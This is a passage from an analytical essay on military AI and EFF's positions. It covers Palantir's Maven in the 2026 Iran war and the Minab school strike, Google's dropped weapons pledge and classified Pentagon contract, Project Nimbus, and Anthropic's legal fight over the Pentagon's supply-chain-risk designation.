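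Maven also expanded well into the later stages of the kill chain. In 2018 its software marked objects in video for an analyst. The current platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other data on one map. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, orders the strike and watches the result on one screen. An algorithm can rank the options. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 people.

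Rozouvan reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, after talking to Palantir staff in May 2026, that parts of the software can be automated to the point where a person only approves the target and the system links the sensor to the weapon. This is target selection, which EFF had advised against, and it comes close to fire control. A person still has to approve, but Eckersley had also warned against leaving people in charge of decisions that algorithms had in effect already shaped.

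The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed, according to CSIS. That averages one target every minute and a half, though many teams worked at once and planners had presumably prepared much of the list beforehand. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

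### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare puts it at more than 170.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026, so what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke to the press. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) explained that the school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and that US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in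 a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

Officials also blamed excessive reliance on AI, a finding that Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists alongside the old intelligence and images. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir denies that its software was at fault. According to 凤凰网, its spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

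How much AI is to blame is still in dispute. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working from old information. A reviewer who didn't compare new satellite photographs with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Both accounts could be true, since the software could have recommended the target from a bad record and a person could have approved it from the same record.

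The reported causes do not closely match any of Eckersley's four dangers. Nobody is known to have tricked a classifier or hacked a computer, and the error began in an ordinary database that could have misled planners in a slower war too. Lewis's Patriot case is closer, because it also involved someone who trusted a system too much. EFF's advice would still have helped, mainly by slowing the pace. With fewer targets a day, staff would have had more time to check recent photographs of each one, and no reason to assume that Maven had done it for them.

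One could also draw the opposite lesson, that Maven needed more data. If someone had connected the analysts' system to the main database, the software might have caught the discrepancy. But the military would have had to ask for that. Lewis told Newsweek in 2026 that militaries rarely request features to prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them", and that the biggest risk was nobody checking results afterwards. His 2018 answer on accountability depended on such checks. At Minab, Central Command's staff relied on Maven to find errors, Palantir said finding them was not its job, and nine months later the public still had no official account of who was responsible.

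### Talks with China

In 2026, the United States and China partly met EFF's call for agreements between rival militaries. After a summit between the two countries' presidents in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

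An incident channel resembles the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which EFF cited as a precedent. It could help officials stop a crisis started by automated systems if the crisis moved slowly enough for them to talk. Eckersley argued that rivals also had to address automated escalation in technical detail while designing their systems, because procedures adopted after deployment would come too late. Neither government has announced any such effort.

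The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further than Trump and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Even a written agreement on those terms would have required less than EFF asked for. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision to strike the school in Minab.

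## Google's removal of its weapons pledge in 2025 and EFF's position since

By 2024, EFF was treating the 2018 AI Principles as a promise that Google should publicly account for. On 27 September that year, Cindy Cohn wrote to Alexandra Walden, Google's global head of human rights, about Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud and AI contract with the Israeli government. The companies signed the $1.2 billion deal in 2021, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

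In EFF's letter *Transparency in Due Diligence and Risk Assessment for Project Nimbus* (2024), Cohn cited press reports that Israeli military officials considered Google's cloud and AI tools critical to their surveillance of Gaza, and that this surveillance covered civilians as well as combatants. Google had promised not to supply AI for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Cohn asked how Google was keeping that promise, whether it denied what the officials had said and, if not, how it reconciled their statements with the promise.

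She also asked what Google had checked before signing, which ministries could use the services, and whether it had consulted independent experts or Palestinians. If a confidentiality clause prevented Google from answering a question, she asked it to say so and disclose the rest. Google could therefore have replied without breaching its contract, which made the letter hard to dismiss.

Cohn set a deadline of 1 November. Neither Google nor Amazon, which had received a similar letter, replied by then. EFF published both letters, arguing that people should be able to trust companies' promises.

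A reported term of the contract may help explain the silence. According to Breese, the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. If so, Google had given up the obvious way to keep its surveillance promise, which was to cut off any agency that made Google break it. Google dropped the promise three months after EFF's deadline.

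### What Google changed

Google announced the revised AI Principles on 4 February 2025 in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The table compares the 2018 text with the revised principles and the post's commitments. It takes some of the revised wording from a letter that Senator Markey's office (2025) published two weeks after the announcement.

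| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Seven objectives and four exclusions | Three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, collaborative progress |
| Weapons | No weapons or other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people | Nothing |
| Surveillance | No technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Nothing |
| Overall harm | No technologies likely to cause overall harm; where the risk is material, benefits must "substantially outweigh the risks" | No exclusion, but Google will assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" |
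| International law and human rights | No technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" such principles, along with "user goals" and "social responsibility" |
| Custom or general-purpose work | One factor in limiting harmful uses | Google will "take into account" which kind of work a project needs |
| National security | Continued work with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training | Companies and governments should together create AI that "supports national security" |

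Google removed the weapons and surveillance exclusions. It also softened the human rights wording, which now promises a process instead of a refusal. That process is also meant to serve "user goals", and a military customer's goals can conflict with human rights. However, the new wording is broader in one respect. It is no longer limited to technologies with an unlawful *purpose*, so Google's due diligence should at least consider how customers use a product.

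Manyika and Hassabis gave three main reasons for the update. AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones. Governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks that companies could follow. They also described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", and said that democracies should lead and that companies sharing their values should work with them.

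Of Google's arguments, only the one about competition explains why it had to remove the weapons exclusion. A company can sell a general-purpose product and still forbid certain uses, as Google does in its terms of service. The common framework Google said it followed, from the US standards agency NIST, is a voluntary guide to managing risk and prohibits nothing.

Google did not acknowledge the removal in the post. When AFP asked about it, a spokesperson referred the agency back to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

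### EFF's reply

EFF called the decision "troubling" and urged Google, and any companies that followed it, to reverse course. It said the likely motive was money, since governments were spending heavily on defence and surveillance technology. In reply to Manyika and Hassabis, it argued that whether a democracy or a dictatorship controls an AI weapon is "of little comfort" to the people it targets, spies on or kills by mistake. This is a good reply to the suggestion that democratic control makes the technology safe, but it doesn't address the claim that a democracy without such weapons would be defenceless against a rival that has them.

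EFF was less careful in describing what Google had removed, and made the old promise sound much stronger than EFF had considered it in 2018. It told readers that Google had previously ruled out AI applications involving "surveillance", but Google had ruled out only surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". EFF knew about this qualifier. It had criticised the phrase as too vague in 2018, and Cohn had quoted it to Google only four months earlier.

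EFF also listed the exclusion on international law and human rights and then wrote, "Those principles are gone now." Google had removed the exclusion, but EFF did not mention that the company still professed to follow the same body of law. EFF relied on that point in an April 2026 post on Nimbus, writing that the revised principles "continue to commit" Google to safeguards that align its work with international law and human rights. EFF acknowledged that the principles no longer rule out whole categories of use.

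The two posts are compatible, and the later one is more accurate. It is also more useful to EFF, which can't easily accuse Google of breaking a promise that EFF itself says no longer exists. But the surviving promise is harder for outsiders to check, because they would have to see Google's due diligence to tell whether it is "appropriate". Under the 2018 exclusion, they only had to learn that Google had built a weapon to say that it had broken its promise.

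On 19 February 2025, Senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch wrote to Sundar Pichai about the loss of limits on "certain surveillance technologies", a more precise description of the change than EFF had given. They asked seven questions, including whether Google was already developing anything that could count as a weapon, and whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before any AI development that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

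By April 2026, according to EFF, Google had repeatedly promised to answer its questions about Nimbus but had taken no meaningful action. Amazon had ignored its letters. EFF now had more evidence. Reporters had found that Google's lawyers and policy staff warned, before the company signed the contract, that its cloud services could be linked to human rights abuses. Microsoft had investigated its Israeli contracts after a leak and found that the government was misusing its services.

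Google maintained that Nimbus was "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads". EFF conceded that conclusive public evidence of misuse had not emerged for every company, but argued that waiting for proof was "willful blindness" when the customer was fighting a war and the contract was secret. That seems right as a reason for Google to investigate before there is proof, because Google has far better access to the facts than its critics. The strength of the evidence matters more when deciding whether to suspend a service, which is a bigger step.

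EFF asked Google and Amazon for three things:

1. An independent human rights assessment of Nimbus, which they would publish.
2. An account of how they enforce their AI principles in high-risk government contracts.
3. A commitment to suspend or restrict services where there is a credible risk of serious harm.

The first two would let outsiders check the due diligence. The third would probably require Google to renegotiate Nimbus, if the contract does forbid the company from cutting off government bodies.

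### Google's classified work for the Pentagon

Google was meanwhile expanding its work for the US military. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Biddle (2026) describes the contracts in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, using more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes for warfighting and intelligence, as well as logistics, that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

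On 27 April 2026 Google amended its contract to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the amendment at 4 p.m. that day. On 1 May the Pentagon listed Google among eight companies with agreements covering its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

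Most of what the public knows about the terms of Google's classified-network contract comes from press reports. As of September, the government had not yet released the contract to The Intercept. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which cites The Information.

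Under the agreement, Google's technology "is not intended" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control, and the Pentagon should avoid these uses. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to offer stronger guarantees against domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of it.

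Restricting the Pentagon to lawful purposes also still allows what many people would call mass surveillance, because US agencies can legally buy people's location and browsing data from brokers and have an AI system combine it into profiles. The limits on surveillance cover only Americans at home, a restriction the 2018 exclusion did not have. Even if the 2026 wording were binding, it would not protect the people Maven filmed abroad or the Palestinians in EFF's Nimbus letter.

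Google defended the agreement as "a responsible approach to supporting national security". It said it was providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms, and mentioned uses such as logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and cybersecurity. It also said it still agreed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This defence is consistent with the revised principles, which treat general-purpose technology differently from custom work, but it fits less well with the promise to change safety settings on request, because a model adjusted for the military is not quite the same product that other customers get.

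There is some evidence that Google still turns down military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a Pentagon drone swarm challenge. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If so, Google was still using its review process after removing the exclusions that process was set up to apply.

More than 600 employees wrote to Pichai on the day Google signed, asking him to reject all classified work. They argued that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Within a week the letter had about a thousand signatures, compared with roughly 4,000 for the 2018 letter. In a memo, Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so.

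A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' position since the Maven protest, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the deal because Google never clearly announced it internally. He said that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone. He was more worried about the precedent, since the terms would be hard to tighten once more capable systems arrived.

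Several people left Google. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, explained his departure in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July. He quotes Hassabis as insisting that Google's AI principles "haven't changed", which can only be true of the 2025 version.

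Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making power grids more efficient, resigned in October over the Pentagon deal and Nimbus. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not work for a company that was going to help kill people. Breese reported that in early November a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce a contract clause forbidding them to criticise Google after they left.

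EFF does not appear to have published a response to Google's classified agreement. Its April post on Nimbus came out before the deal, and its later posts on military AI concern Anthropic.

### EFF and the Anthropic dispute

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had refused terms like those Google accepted. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told it to remove every restriction on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company on 24 February 2026 and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services.

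EFF sided with Anthropic before the deadline. *Tech Companies Shouldn’t Be Bullied Into Doing Surveillance* argued that Anthropic should refuse both uses, and that all technology companies "would do best to refuse to become yet another tool of surveillance". EFF added that companies often break their own human rights policies for profit, and that government pressure shouldn't become another reason to break them.

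Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The same day, Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, which then sued.

EFF and other groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic on free speech grounds. They argued that the government was punishing the company for its public statements. They also argued, more ambitiously, that because developing a language model involves many expressive choices, forcing a company to rewrite its code without guardrails compels it to express something different.

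Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Lin (2026) said the order did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from moving to other AI providers. In June EFF joined a second brief with the free speech group FIRE, the libertarian Cato Institute and others (*Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026).

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under the law on supply chain risks. The government had undermined its own case. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security shortly before he called it a threat, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards.

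EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed the ruling but noted that Lin had not decided whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech. Another AI company that rejected the same contract terms without commenting publicly couldn't say that the government was punishing its criticism, so its free speech claim would depend on that question. It could still argue, as Anthropic did successfully, that the designation exceeded what the statute allows and that it had no chance to respond beforehand.

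Those arguments failed a month later in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September it voted two to one to uphold another designation of Anthropic, which the Pentagon had made under a separate law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered.

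Lin's ruling remained in effect, but Anthropic was still subject to the other designation. Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

The Pentagon's best argument is that a private company shouldn't set limits on an elected government, which is a reasonable objection. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. EFF partly agrees. It doesn't want people's privacy to depend on "the whims of CEOs", and it argued in a post on the dispute that Congress and the courts should restrict surveillance. It pointed to a bill to stop the government from buying personal data, which passed the House in 2024 and then stalled in the Senate. Until Congress acts, EFF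 wants companies to be free to refuse.

A law of that kind would settle part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but it would not address autonomous weapons or the selection of targets abroad, which EFF asked Google about in 2018. Other groups took those issues to Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, arguing that an operator with less time than that may approve the system's choices without judging them.
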